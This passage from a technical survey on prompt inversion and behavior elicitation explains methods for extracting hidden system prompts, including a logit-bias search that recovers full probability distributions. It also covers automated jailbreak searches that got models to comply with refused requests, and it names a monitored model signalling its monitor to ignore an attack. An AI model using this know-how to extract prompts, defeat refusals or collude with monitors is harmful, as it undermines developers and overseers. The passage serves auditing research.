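Scoring by position heavily penalizes paraphrases. If the true prompt is "how can I lower my rent" and the guess is "please explain how can I lower my rent", the guess contains every word of the original but scores zero because none is in the same position. This probably accounts for part of output2prompt's low exact score, since its ROUGE-L is slightly higher than that of previous-token prediction. Its Token F1 is also far too low for a measure that ignores order, so that score probably depends on position as well. BLEU doesn't, and previous-token prediction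 leads on it by 63.1 to 40.6. Previous-token prediction was therefore better at recovering wording in this test, though by less than the exact scores suggest, and output2prompt was slightly better at recovering the gist.

### How far the result extends

The test favored previous-token prediction in several ways. The prompts were only about 25 to 30 tokens long, the target was tiny by current standards, and the inverse model had the same design and tokenizer as the target. Some outputs also revealed much of the prompt. In one example, a user asked for steps to create a Pinterest advertising campaign for a brand called Semilac. The output began "Let me know if there are any other steps I could take", as if the target were still writing the user's message, and then mentioned both Pinterest and Semilac.

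The 400 training prompts also came from the same collection as the test prompts. In another experiment, Suhail and colleagues fine-tuned the inverse model on 30,000 prompts from the instruction collection instead and tested it on ShareGPT. BLEU fell from 63.1 to 25.8. An output2prompt variant trained on the same instruction collection, also without ShareGPT prompts, scored 34.3. The inverse model therefore lost its advantage in wording without a few hundred training prompts from the test collection. This comparison suggests that the 400 prompts matter for more than learning formatting, which the researchers describe as their main purpose.

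Changing the target also reduced accuracy. With outputs from Llama-2 7B Chat, the exact score fell from 64.8 to 17 and ROUGE-L from 67 to 33. Cosine similarity fell only from 86 to 84, which is another reason to distrust it. The Llama target was larger than the Qwen one and had a different design and tokenizer, so it's unclear which difference caused the drop.

The experiments also don't establish that the better results come from reading backward. The researchers gave output2prompt the same Qwen design in place of T5, and it still did poorly. But that version did not train on the texts generated from single tokens, so it differed in its data as well as its direction. A fairer test would train two Qwen networks on the same generated texts and the same 400 prompts, with one writing the prompt from last token to first and the other from first to last.

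It is also unclear whether post-training makes prompts easier to recover. Previous-token prediction scored 63.1 BLEU on the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B and 40.6 on the base version. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse with Llama-2, where output2prompt scored 56.8 on the chat version and 67.7 on the base version. The two studies used different prompts, models and sampling settings, so the effect of post-training may depend on any of these.

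Previous-token prediction requires many queries before it can recover anything. In each pass through the vocabulary, the target generates about 38 million tokens, which took about an hour on one GPU. Output2prompt's training set contains 1.92 million outputs of up to 64 tokens, or at most 123 million tokens, about as many as three passes generate. Reverse prompt engineering needs no training, but it makes about 230 queries and generates about 30,000 tokens for every prompt it recovers. It therefore requires far fewer tokens when an auditor wants to recover only one system prompt. A trained inverse model requires fewer tokens overall only after a thousand or more prompts.

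### Replaying a recovered prompt

Step 6 of the procedure, called replay here, is to run the recovered prompt through the target. Li and Klabjan use it to choose among candidates, and Suhail and colleagues use it to test the final result. Replay can show that a prompt can produce an output like the original, but not that it was the prompt used.

Reverse prompt engineering recovered prompts that were far from the originals, with a cosine similarity of 65.3. But when the researchers ran these prompts, the outputs had a similarity of 88.8 to the original outputs, about the same as for previous-token prediction. The drawing of a cat illustrates how this can happen, because a simple request for a cat would reproduce the drawing. Replay would therefore favor that request even though it omits the instruction to explain nothing.

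Loose scoring can also make a failed replay look like a success. In one of Suhail and colleagues' examples, the user asked whether it is appropriate to coordinate prices with competitors. The recovered prompt was about making a market less difficult for a product that is "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier". The researchers say the resulting output aligns closely with the original. Both outputs give general business advice, but the second omits price coordination, the part that would matter to an auditor looking for illegal conduct.

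To interpret a replay score, an auditor needs to know how much the target's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Running one known prompt several times gives a realistic upper limit for the score, and running unrelated prompts on the same broad topic gives a lower limit. A recovered prompt that scores no better than the unrelated ones has little support.

When replaying a system prompt, the auditor also needs to ask new questions. Different instructions may fit the collected outputs equally well, as with the shopping assistant, so the auditor should replay each one with a question they would lead the model to answer differently, then compare the answers with the real assistant's. This requires a copy of the underlying model without the developer's instructions, because if the auditor pastes a guessed system prompt into the product itself, the real one will still affect the answers.

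### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they require and in how much wording they recover.

| Method | Access to the target | Outputs per hidden prompt | Training data | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output2prompt | Text | 64, or fewer with lower accuracy | 30,000 prompts with 64 outputs each | Some exact wording for familiar kinds of prompts, otherwise gist |
| Reverse prompt engineering | Text, including outputs from guessed prompts | 5 | None | Gist |
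| DORY | Text and token probabilities | 1 | A few worked examples | Gist and some key words |
| Ye and colleagues | Text and weights | 1 for user prompts, 8 for system prompts | 15,000 prompts per dataset | Mostly gist |
| Previous-token prediction | Text continued from single tokens; the tokenizer for exact wording | 1 | About 150,000 generated texts per pass, plus 400 prompts | Much of the wording of short prompts, if the model and the kind of prompt match |

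An auditor with access only to a public chatbot could try to recover its hidden system prompt using output2prompt's four requests or reverse prompt engineering. Either method would probably indicate the assistant's role and main topics, but could easily miss a single unusual instruction.

Previous-token prediction has recovered the wording of prompts most accurately, but Suhail and colleagues tested it only on user prompts. It would also be hard to apply to a commercial chatbot, which normally places its system prompt and formatting before anything the user types. The auditor therefore could not make the target continue from a single bare token, and every text generated for training would reflect the hidden instructions. If the developer or an open release provides the underlying model without those instructions, the auditor could train the inverse model on text from that model. The 400 fine-tuning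 examples would then have to pair the model's replies with system prompts that the auditor made up.

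## Recovering prompts from probabilities and internal states

A model's text shows only the token picked at each step, but the model also assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An auditor who can read these probabilities gets tens of thousands of numbers per step instead of one token, and all of them depend on the whole prompt.

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, tested how much information about the prompt next-token probabilities retain. They replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym, then compared the probabilities for the original and edited versions. Far from the swapped word, the KL divergence could be close to zero, so the model would write almost the same text either way. But the probabilities still differed when stored at 16-bit precision. Much of the difference was in tokens so improbable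 that the model would almost never pick them, so sampled text tends not to reveal it.

### Inverting a single set of probabilities

At each step, Llama-2 assigns a probability to each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Morris and colleagues trained a version of T5 to recover the prompt from one such set of probabilities. T5's encoder takes a sequence of 768-number vectors, one per token. Compressing all 32,000 numbers into one vector would lose information, so the researchers took the logarithms of the probabilities and split the list into 42 pieces of up to 768 numbers. Each piece goes through its own small network, and the encoder processes the results as if they were 42 tokens. The decoder then generates the prompt from left to right.

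The inverse model trained on a collection of 2.33 million prompts. On held-out prompts from the same collection, it recovered word for word 27% of those given to the Llama-2 7B base model, with a BLEU of 59 and a token F1 of 78. For the chat version, it recovered 23% exactly, with a BLEU of 58. A comparison model that read one sampled answer from the chat version recovered no prompts exactly and had a BLEU of 26.

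The method was weak at recovering names. One prompt asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in 1937, the year he published "Of Mice and Men". The recovered prompt asked whether "The Catcher in the Rye" won the Pulitzer Prize in 1951. It kept the form of the question but not its subject. That is a bad error for an auditor who wants to know which product an assistant promotes.

The inverse model needed almost the whole distribution to work well, but many commercial interfaces return only text or a handful of top probabilities. Some also let users add a bias to any token's score, and Morris and colleagues showed how to use this to recover the full distribution. At temperature 0, the model always returns its most probable token. Suppose that token has a log-probability of −0.1 and the auditor wants to measure another whose log-probability is −9.1. Adding a bias of 8.9 to the second token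 changes nothing, while a bias of 9.1 makes the model return it. By repeatedly halving the interval, the auditor finds that the switch happens at 9.0, which is the difference between the two log-probabilities. Doing this for every token gives all the probabilities relative to the top one, and the auditor can then calculate their actual values because they must sum to 1. At 16 bits of precision, recovering one distribution takes about half a million queries.

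Morris and colleagues conclude that the only foolproof protection is to return nothing but text generated at temperature 0. But their own search works under those conditions, so a provider would also have to remove the bias option. Even then, the text would reveal something about the prompt.

### Compressing many steps without loss

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduces PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), a method that uses the probabilities from many generation steps at once. It works because a set of 32,000 probabilities contains far fewer than 32,000 independent numbers.

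At each step, the network's last layer produces an internal state h, a list of D numbers. For Llama-2 7B, D is 4,096. The model also has a fixed table of weights with one row, wᵢ, for each token. It multiplies each row by h to get a score for that token and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ · h) / Z

Z is the same for every token and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and subtracting the log-probability of some reference token r removes it:

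log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

The right-hand side is linear in h, so D of these differences give D linear equations in D unknowns. Unless some of the equations are redundant, they determine h and therefore all the other probabilities.

A toy model has four tokens, a state of two numbers, and an output matrix with rows (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The fourth token's score is always the sum of the second and third. If the first three probabilities are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, the fourth must be 2 × 3 = 6 on the same scale, so the probabilities are 1/12, 1/6, 1/4 and 1/2. An auditor who knows the ratio of the first three can therefore calculate the fourth without measuring it.

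The auditor doesn't need to know the table of weights. The table is the same for every prompt, so the inverse model can learn to work with whatever mixture of h's entries the differences provide. In practice, Nazir and colleagues used D + 100 randomly chosen tokens, because some tokens have nearly redundant rows. They estimate that one step of GPT-3.5 Turbo requires about 4,600 log-probabilities instead of 100,277, so 21 compressed steps require fewer log-probabilities than one uncompressed step.

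The table shows the percentage of prompts that each method recovered exactly from Llama-2 7B Chat. All the inverse models trained on general instructions, so the other two columns test unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

| Method | What it reads | General instructions | Coding prompts | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output2prompt | 64 text answers | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
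| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities at one step | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| PILS | Probabilities at one step | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| PILS | Probabilities at 64 steps | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

With a single step, PILS does about as well as the older method on familiar prompts and worse on the others, so its advantage comes from the extra steps. The inverse model in the last row was trained on only 32 steps per prompt, but its accuracy kept rising when it was given more.

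### Repetition, system prompts and transfer

Extra steps help partly because models repeat their prompts. Base models often repeat them verbatim, while chat models tend to paraphrase. Nazir and colleagues tracked when each word of a prompt became recoverable. In one case, "afraid" became recoverable when the output reached "fear". But "felt" became recoverable at "have", so repetition isn't the whole explanation.

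Asking a model for its prompt can work better than inversion when the model repeats its prompt freely. The best of 20 handwritten requests recovered 61.5% of coding prompts from the base model, compared with 48.1% for PILS. The researchers picked that request after seeing the results, which inflates its score. None of the 20 requests recovered any prompt exactly from the chat model. PILS also did worse on Llama 3 Instruct, recovering 32.6% of general instructions and 5.1% of the Anthropic prompts. Nazir and colleagues suspect that this model's more thorough post-training made it harder to invert. If so, current chatbots may be even harder to invert.

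System prompts were much harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues report no exact-match rate for them. On two public collections, PILS scored 7.7 and 10.8 on BLEU. Its token F1 scores were 38.3 and 34.1, against 88.9 for general instructions. Fine-tuning on 50 system prompts from each collection raised the F1 scores to 50.7 and 43.7, so unfamiliar material accounts for some of the difficulty. They attribute the rest to post-training that discourages models from revealing their system prompts. Using probabilities still worked better than using text alone (output2prompt, a text-only method, scored 25.3 and 32.2 on F1), but an auditor would miss much of the wording.

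PILS also transfers poorly to other models. To apply an inverse model trained on Llama-2 to Mistral 7B, the researchers used the 24,184 tokens that the two models' vocabularies share. They looked for the Llama-2 internal state whose scores for those tokens came closest to Mistral's log-probabilities, then gave the resulting probabilities to the inverse model. Token F1 was 37.7 on Mistral and 47.4 on the larger Llama-2 13B, compared with 84.2 on the original Llama-2 target. Output2prompt, which reads only text, scored 61.0 on Mistral. PILS probably transfers worse because it learns to use numerical quirks of one model, and text contains fewer of these. An auditor who wants the higher accuracy of PILS must therefore train a new inverse model for each target.

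### Why different prompts leave different internal states

PILS fails on about half of the general instructions, which could mean that the information is gone or that the inverse model can't extract it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove that, for almost all models, the information is still there, because no two prompts give the same internal state at the last token. This property, called injectivity, applies to the internal state, not the text of the reply. Many people missed this distinction, and a blog post about the paper describes thousands of social media users posting ChatGPT screenshots to "disprove" it.

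The theorem covers standard forward transformers with a finite vocabulary and context length. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Most modern components qualify, but the older ReLU function does not because it has a sharp corner. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient steps with sizes between 0 and 1.

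The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' last states as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic because all its parts are. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, θ² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1, and a random real number has probability 0 of being either. To show that the distance is not zero everywhere, the researchers construct one set of weights that gives the two prompts different last states, by making part of the network copy the first differing token into the last position. Random initial weights therefore give any two prompts different last states with probability 1. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the same holds for all pairs at once.

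Training could cause collisions if it moved the weights onto one of the exceptional sets. The paper shows that a gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights but cannot flatten a region with volume into a set with zero volume. Someone could still build a model with collisions by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

The differences used in PILS determine the last state, so a single complete set of next-token probabilities should in principle identify the entire prompt. This is in line with the extension of the theorem by Hu and colleagues.

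On a real computer, different prompts can't always produce different final states. The final state of Llama-3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 can carry about 17 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible final states, so some prompts must share one. Nearly all of those prompts would be gibberish, so this doesn't show that any two sensible prompts share a state. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) gives a more specific case, in which two prompts differ only by one extra repetition of the last token. As the prompts get longer, their final states can become too close for the computer to distinguish.

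Nikolaou and colleagues compared the internal states that 100,000 prompts produced in each of six models, about 5 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions, meaning no two states within 0.000001 of each other. In the final layer of Llama-3.1 8B, the closest two states were 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each, which gave 343 billion pairs per model and again no collisions. Rounding the weights to 4 bits didn't produce any either.

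Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, rounded the internal states instead of the weights. No collisions appeared at 8 bits, but a few did at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. These searches are weak tests. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that models almost always pass them on a finite dataset because their outputs have so many dimensions. It proposes calling a model invertible only if someone can actually find the inverse.

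### Recovering the prompt one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, can recover prompts, but it requires the target model's weights and its internal states at every position in some layer. It relies on a forward model's state at each position depending only on the tokens up to that point.

Suppose SipIt is recovering the prompt "The guard unlocked the door." from a model's internal states. The first state depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until "The" reproduces that state. It then tries "The" followed by each candidate for the second token until "guard" reproduces the second state. The number of trials is at most the prompt length times the vocabulary size, whereas searching over whole prompts would mean trying every combination of tokens. SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It tolerates noise in the states smaller than half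 the smallest distance between the states of any two candidates.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's internal states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. On versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SipIt recovered all 50 ten-token prompts, averaging 112 and 549 seconds respectively. It tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

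Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, confirmed the result with the released code, which recovered 100 ten-token prompts from GPT-2 without error at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own variant was slower and recovered at most 97.5% of prompts, with most errors on common function words. Its mistakes were easy to detect because, once it chose a wrong token, the mismatch between the computed and observed states rose by about ten orders of magnitude by the end of the prompt.

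A candidate prompt that reproduces the observed internal states at every position is therefore almost certainly the prompt the model received. Such a match is much stronger evidence than a match in a replay that compares only texts.

The access requirements limit SipIt's use. Recovering a prompt efficiently from the last state alone remains an open problem. A trained inverse model can work without the weights, but less accurately. The one in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reached an F1 of 81.6 on inputs of about 1,000 tokens. Developers may also refuse to share internal states, because that amounts to sharing their users' messages.

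Internal states may be more useful for checking a system prompt that the developer has disclosed. If the developer also supplied states recorded from the live product, the auditor could run the disclosed prompt through the model once and compare the resulting states with the recorded ones. This would require no search, but the auditor would have to trust that the recorded states came from the product and allow for small rounding differences between machines.

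### What an exact prompt leaves out

The injectivity theorem and SipIt's guarantee both apply to an untrained transformer with random weights. An auditor could therefore recover a prompt about the capital of Australia from a network that has learned no English, so exact recovery is no evidence that a model understood the prompt, believed it or knows anything about its subject.

Recovery also doesn't show which parts of the prompt the model used. In the synonym experiment, traces of the original word remained in the probabilities long after they had stopped making any practical difference to the predictions. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes the relationship between recoverable information and what the model relies on for prediction as an open question. An auditor might recover an instruction to hide a product's defect and still not know whether the assistant follows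 it. To find out, the auditor would have to remove or change the instruction and see whether the answers change.

Some methods try to recover more than the prompt from a target model's internal states. They insert the states into a second language model, called a verbalizer, and ask it questions in plain English. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers come from the states or could come from the prompt alone. On six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, a trained verbalizer for Llama-3.1 8B answered 64% correctly on average. An ordinary copy of the model, given only the prompt and the question, also scored 64%. When an inverse model reconstructed the prompts from the states, a model given only these imperfect reconstructions again averaged 64%. High scores on such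 questions therefore can't show that a verbalizer reads anything beyond the prompt.

A harder test used invented people with invented home countries, foods and sports. Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of these people and confirmed that it had learned the facts. Two verbalizers that had never seen the biographies scored 0% on all six attributes. The researchers then reversed the setup so that only the verbalizers had seen the biographies. The verbalizers now answered between 12% and 50% of the questions correctly, although the target did not know the facts. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had few possible values. But the result suggests that verbalizers report their own knowledge as if it were the target's. A backward model that names Daphne Barrington regardless of what the target has stored poses the same risk.

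The zeros don't prove that the target's states lacked the facts. The target may look up a person's favorite food only when a question calls for it, or the verbalizers may be unable to express invented words they have never seen. The experiments also used only models with about 8 billion parameters.

Prompt recovery can serve as a control for this problem. If a verbalizer with access to the target's states does no better than a reader who has only the recovered prompt, its answers are not evidence that the target knows anything beyond the prompt. To also rule out the verbalizer's own knowledge as the source of its answers, Li and colleagues suggest asking questions that the target and the verbalizer would answer differently, then checking whether the target's states change the verbalizer's answer.

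## Finding inputs that would produce a given output

Prompt recovery starts from an output that a model has already written. An auditor may also want to know what would cause a worrying output that has never occurred, such as a coding agent inserting a backdoor. Ordinary testing may not reveal such causes. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that an evaluation might cover only thousands of examples. A behavior that follows one query in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but would appear about 1,000 times in a billion real queries.

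In *eliciting bad contexts*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute describe the task as finding "a string that when run through the same model produces a bad result". They give two uses besides finding the conditions for sabotage. The first is detecting collusion between a model and another model that monitors it for attacks. The monitored model might include an innocent-looking signal that makes the monitor ignore an attack, and that signal is a bad context for the monitor. The second is finding an argument that would change who wins a debate, when the models trained to debate each other systematically avoid it.

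People can confirm that a context makes a model misbehave by running it and reading the output, which they can't do with latent knowledge. But finding such a context probably requires white-box access, and the researchers knew of no method that worked. One reader doubted that models hold a list of situations in which they would misbehave, since a model may decide only after reasoning about the situation. If so, a search has to construct scenarios realistic enough to trigger that reasoning.

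### Almost any output can be forced

Another reader objected that with enough optimization, a language model will produce nearly anything. The reader cited a scaling law under which controlling the embedding at a single position can dictate about 124 output tokens half the time. Choosing ordinary tokens gives less control than choosing an embedding freely, but it can still force outputs. If the objection is right, the existence of a context that produces a bad output would not distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

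A third reader suggested restricting the search to plausible inputs, for example those with low perplexity. The probability of an output y in ordinary use shows why this helps:

P(y) = Σ P(x) × P(y | x)

The sum runs over all prompts x. Suppose a string of random symbols produces the bad output 90% of the time, but a user types it only once in 10⁴⁰ queries. A routine request to tidy up a login page makes up one query in 10,000 and produces the bad output 1% of the time. The random string adds essentially nothing to the sum, while the routine request alone causes the bad output once in a million queries. The auditor should therefore look for prompts with a large product of prior and likelihood, but many search methods use only the likelihood.

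### Changing one token at a time

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, turned auditing into a search problem. The auditor writes a score φ(x, o) that is high for the kind of prompt x and output o that would be worrying, such as a polite prompt with a toxic output. The search looks for a high-scoring pair in which o is the model's greedy completion of x, meaning the text it writes when it always picks the most probable token. Greedy completion changes in jumps, so gradients can't guide a search for it. Jones and colleagues therefore maximize

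φ(x, o) + λ log P(o | x)

where λ sets how much the output's probability counts. If P(o | x) exceeds 0.5, then each token of o must also have a probability above 0.5, so no other token can beat it and o is the greedy completion.

The ARCA algorithm changes one token of the prompt or output at a time. Scoring every possible replacement exactly would take one run of the model per token in the vocabulary, so ARCA uses gradients to estimate the effect of each replacement, then computes exact scores only for the most promising ones.

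In one test, the researchers searched for prompts that would make GPT-2 output specific toxic phrases. The prompts could not share any tokens with the output. For three-token phrases, every method failed more often than it succeeded. Among the phrases for which at least one method found a prompt, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 29% and 4% for two earlier methods. In another test, the target outputs were the names of US senators. ARCA found that GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with "John Cornyn", who represents Texas. An auditor could use a prompt like this because it is readable and exposes a factual error.

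Many of ARCA's other prompts were gibberish. To get more natural ones, the researchers rewarded prompts to which the model assigned high probability and kept the opening words fixed. They also had to change how they measured toxicity, because when a neural network judged it, the search found non-toxic text that the network rated as toxic. Confirming a bad context is therefore harder than it sounds, because a search that relies on an automatic judge will also find text that the judge mislabels.

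A failed search is hard to interpret because there may be no prompt that produces the output, or the algorithm may have missed one that does. According to Jones and colleagues, certifying that a model lacks a particular failure is an unsolved problem.

### Letting a backward model guide the search

A backward model supplies the search with natural text. Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models*, trained one with 160 million parameters and gave it toxic statements so that it would propose text likely to come before them. They used it to guide a beam search for prefixes that made a forward model likely to produce those statements. A beam search builds candidates token by token and keeps only the most promising at each step. Working backward suits this task because every partial prefix sits directly before the output, so a forward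 model can score it immediately.

They compared their method with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), then the leading attack. GCG starts with an arbitrary string, uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tests many of them and keeps the best. It needs the target model's weights and a lot of computation. With the settings listed in *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), one search takes 700 rounds of 700 candidates each, or about 490,000 runs of the model.

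The target was Pythia-160m, a small base model. The backward model's prefixes made the toxic statements more probable than GCG's prefixes did, and were also more likely to draw toxic replies from Llama 2. In another version of their abstract, Pfau and colleagues conclude that backward models can find natural-language prompts efficiently even though backward prediction is inherently hard.

Better transfer is useful to an auditor who can't run a search on the model of interest. But a prefix that works on many models may reveal little about any particular one. If a hostile opening leads most models to a hostile continuation, the result mainly reflects how people write. To find a fault specific to one model, the auditor should run the same prefix on comparable models and look for a difference. Both models in the main comparison were also tiny, and Pythia-160m had not been trained to refuse anything.

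### Training an investigator

A new search for every output is expensive. The method in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* instead trains one model, the investigator, to write prompts for many different outputs. In the main experiments, the investigator started as a copy of Llama-3.1 8B, and the target was also a Llama-3.1 8B model. The investigator writes prompts from left to right, so it is an inverse model and not a backward one. Training has three stages:

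1. Take a million 64-token passages from the web and have the target continue each one. Train the investigator to predict the passage from the continuation.
2. Give the investigator new outputs and have it write several prompts for each. Compare the prompts in pairs by the log-probability that the target gives the desired output, and train the investigator to favor the better one. This is direct preference optimization (DPO).
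3. Repeat the preference training from the first-stage model, with a penalty on prompts that earlier investigators would have written.

Preference training needs the penalty because, on its own, it tends to settle on one trick, such as "repeat after me" followed by the desired output. This works but reveals nothing about the target. Once the penalty ruled it out, later rounds produced prompts that supplied background facts or led naturally into the output.

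The table shows results for 4,096 outputs that the target itself generated. A log-probability closer to zero is better, and a higher entropy means more varied prompts.

| Investigator | Average log-probability of the output | With the best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| After stage 2 | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| Four rounds combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

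The combined investigators did worse on average than the stage 2 investigator, but their best prompts were better. This suits an auditor, who can test several prompts and needs only one that works.

The training goal is closely related to Bayes' rule. If q(x | y) is the probability that the investigator writes prompt x for output y, training tries to maximize the average of

log P(y | x) + β₂ log P(x) − β₁ log q(x | y)

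where P is the target's probability. The first term rewards prompts that work, the second rewards natural text, and the third rewards variety. When β₁ and β₂ are both 1, this average equals log P(y) minus the KL divergence between q and the target's posterior. Since log P(y) doesn't depend on the investigator, the best possible investigator then samples from the posterior.

However, the experiment in the table used β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.1. With these values, the ideal q is proportional to P(y | x)^1.67 × P(x)^0.17, so the likelihood counts ten times as heavily as the prior. The prompts are still fairly readable, probably because the investigator started as a language model. But how often it proposes a prompt is not an estimate of how often that prompt would occur.

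### What the investigators found

The researchers tested the method on 50 standard requests that a model should refuse. For every request, at least one of 25 prompts got Llama-3.1 8B to comply, although the automatic grader sometimes counted harmless replies as successes. The same prompts worked on 28% of the requests with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024. These investigators were trained on real user conversations, which may include attacks that people had invented. When the first training stage used synthetic conversations instead, success fell to 8% or less on GPT-4o and to zero on Claude, but stayed at 100% on Llama. Much of the transfer to other models may therefore have come from those attacks.

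Specifying a kind of behavior is often more useful for an audit than specifying exact words. Another experiment tested whether prompts could get the target to endorse common misconceptions. One model wrote a response that expressed the misconception, and the investigator wrote a prompt for that response. At least one of 25 prompts worked for 85.2% of the misconceptions. The figure was 81.7% without preference training, so most of the success came from fitting the inverse model.

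Some of these successes are more informative than others. To elicit the claim that red angers bulls, the investigator asked an ordinary question about the visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke a bull, and the target's reply implied that the cape's color matters. To elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a first-person account of being bitten, and the target continued the story. The target could write this story without believing in vampires. The judge was the same Llama model as the target, so it may share the target's errors.

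### Rare behaviors and realistic queries

Preference training needs some prompts that work better than others, and there may be none when the behavior is rare. If a behavior appears in one reply in 10,000, a set of 100 sampled replies will contain no example 99% of the time. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk from the nonprofit lab Transluce, describes a remedy called the propensity bound. A separate model writes replies that show the behavior, and the target's probabilities for them give a lower bound on how often the behavior occurs. For example, if the target gives a set of distinct bad replies a total probability of 1 in 10,000, it must behave badly at least that often. The investigator can then learn to raise this bound before the target has produced any bad replies.

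Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the search to whole conversations in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They classify inverse models as offline methods, because they learn from the target's answers to queries chosen in advance. Online methods keep querying the target with their own prompts and learn from the results. With a few thousand queries, online methods got models to contradict themselves or abandon correct answers under pressure 45% of the time. They made models fail 19% of the time on a test of remembering earlier instructions and 77% of the time on requests that a model should refuse. Fixed test questions found almost no failures in models released after the questions were written. Offline methods had some success on two of the three tasks, and an inverse model can be reused for many outputs, while online training normally starts again for each new behavior.

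Another way to avoid forced outputs is to search for types of query. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for categories of user request, stated in plain language, that cause a model to violate its developer's description of how it should behave. A category has to be general enough to occur in real use, and a fault that appears throughout a category is harder to dismiss as a chance effect of one string.

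### Pseudoprompts and evil twins

A search that considers only likelihood tends to find pseudoprompts. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) gives an example from a children's story. The real opening describes a boy who regrets ignoring his mother and hopes someone will help him. The model's loss on the next few words was 11.55 with this opening. GCG found a replacement that begins "Boboach att ag ChS asked cake" and reduces the loss to 10.11. If these losses are totals in nats, the gibberish made the true continuation about four times as probable as the real opening did.

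The number of possible strings explains much of this. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ strings of ten tokens, and nearly all are nonsense. A tiny fraction of these nonsense strings happen to push the model toward the desired output, and an optimizer is good at finding them.

In 2023, Melamed and colleagues used the term "evil twins" for pseudoprompts that are counterparts of a specific real prompt. According to Nando Tezoh and colleagues' summary of that work, an evil twin elicits the same behavior from the model as the real question does. Adding a reward for fluency made the twins readable but did not make them resemble the real question. Later studies found that evil twins mix language-like tokens with tokens that have no linguistic role.

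An evil twin passes the replay test from prompt recovery. It also shows that readability isn't enough, because a fluent prompt can produce the right output and still be about something else.

### BayesPrompt

Nando Tezoh and colleagues' remedy, BayesPrompt, is to put the prior back. For an answer a and a question q, they replace the usual loss, −log P(a | q), with

−log P(a | q) − log P(q)

Suppose a real question has a loss of 2 nats on the answer and 30 on its own wording, while a string of gibberish has 0.5 on the answer and 120 on its wording. The gibberish's loss is 1.5 nats lower if only the answer counts, but 88.5 nats higher if the wording counts too.

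As described earlier, BayesPrompt edits a backward model's first guess and corrects for how readily the editing model proposes each change. This is a sampling method called the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. At each step it proposes to replace tokens (60% of the time), insert one (20%) or delete one (20%). It accepts a change from q to q′ with probability

min(1, [P(a, q′) × Q(q | q′)] / [P(a, q) × Q(q′ | q)])

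Q(q′ | q) is the probability of proposing q′ from q. If the new question has half the joint probability of the old one, and the proposing model assigns a probability of 0.20 to the new word and 0.05 to the old word, the acceptance probability is 0.5 × 0.05 / 0.20, or 12.5%.

The researchers tested BayesPrompt on 371 questions from a public trivia dataset, using Llama-3.2-1B. They compared it with GCG, a version of GCG that includes the prior (GCG-Reg), and GD-PEZ, which optimizes embeddings and converts them to tokens. GCG's prompts made the answer more probable than the true questions did, but they were unreadable. BayesPrompt's questions were the most fluent of the four methods', though they made the answer slightly less probable than the true questions did. When a language model picked the most plausible question for each answer, it picked BayesPrompt's 329 times, GD-PEZ's 23, GCG's 13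 and GCG-Reg's 6.

This count exaggerates the advantage of the sampling algorithm. The other methods started from random strings, while BayesPrompt started from a fluent question. When GCG-Reg also started from the backward model's question, it came close to BayesPrompt on fluency and the probability of the answer, but the researchers did not repeat the comparison with these prompts. The judge's instructions also told it to consider naturalness and non-English characters, which counts heavily against gibberish. The comparison supports using a prior and a good starting point, but it provides little evidence that one search algorithm is better than another.

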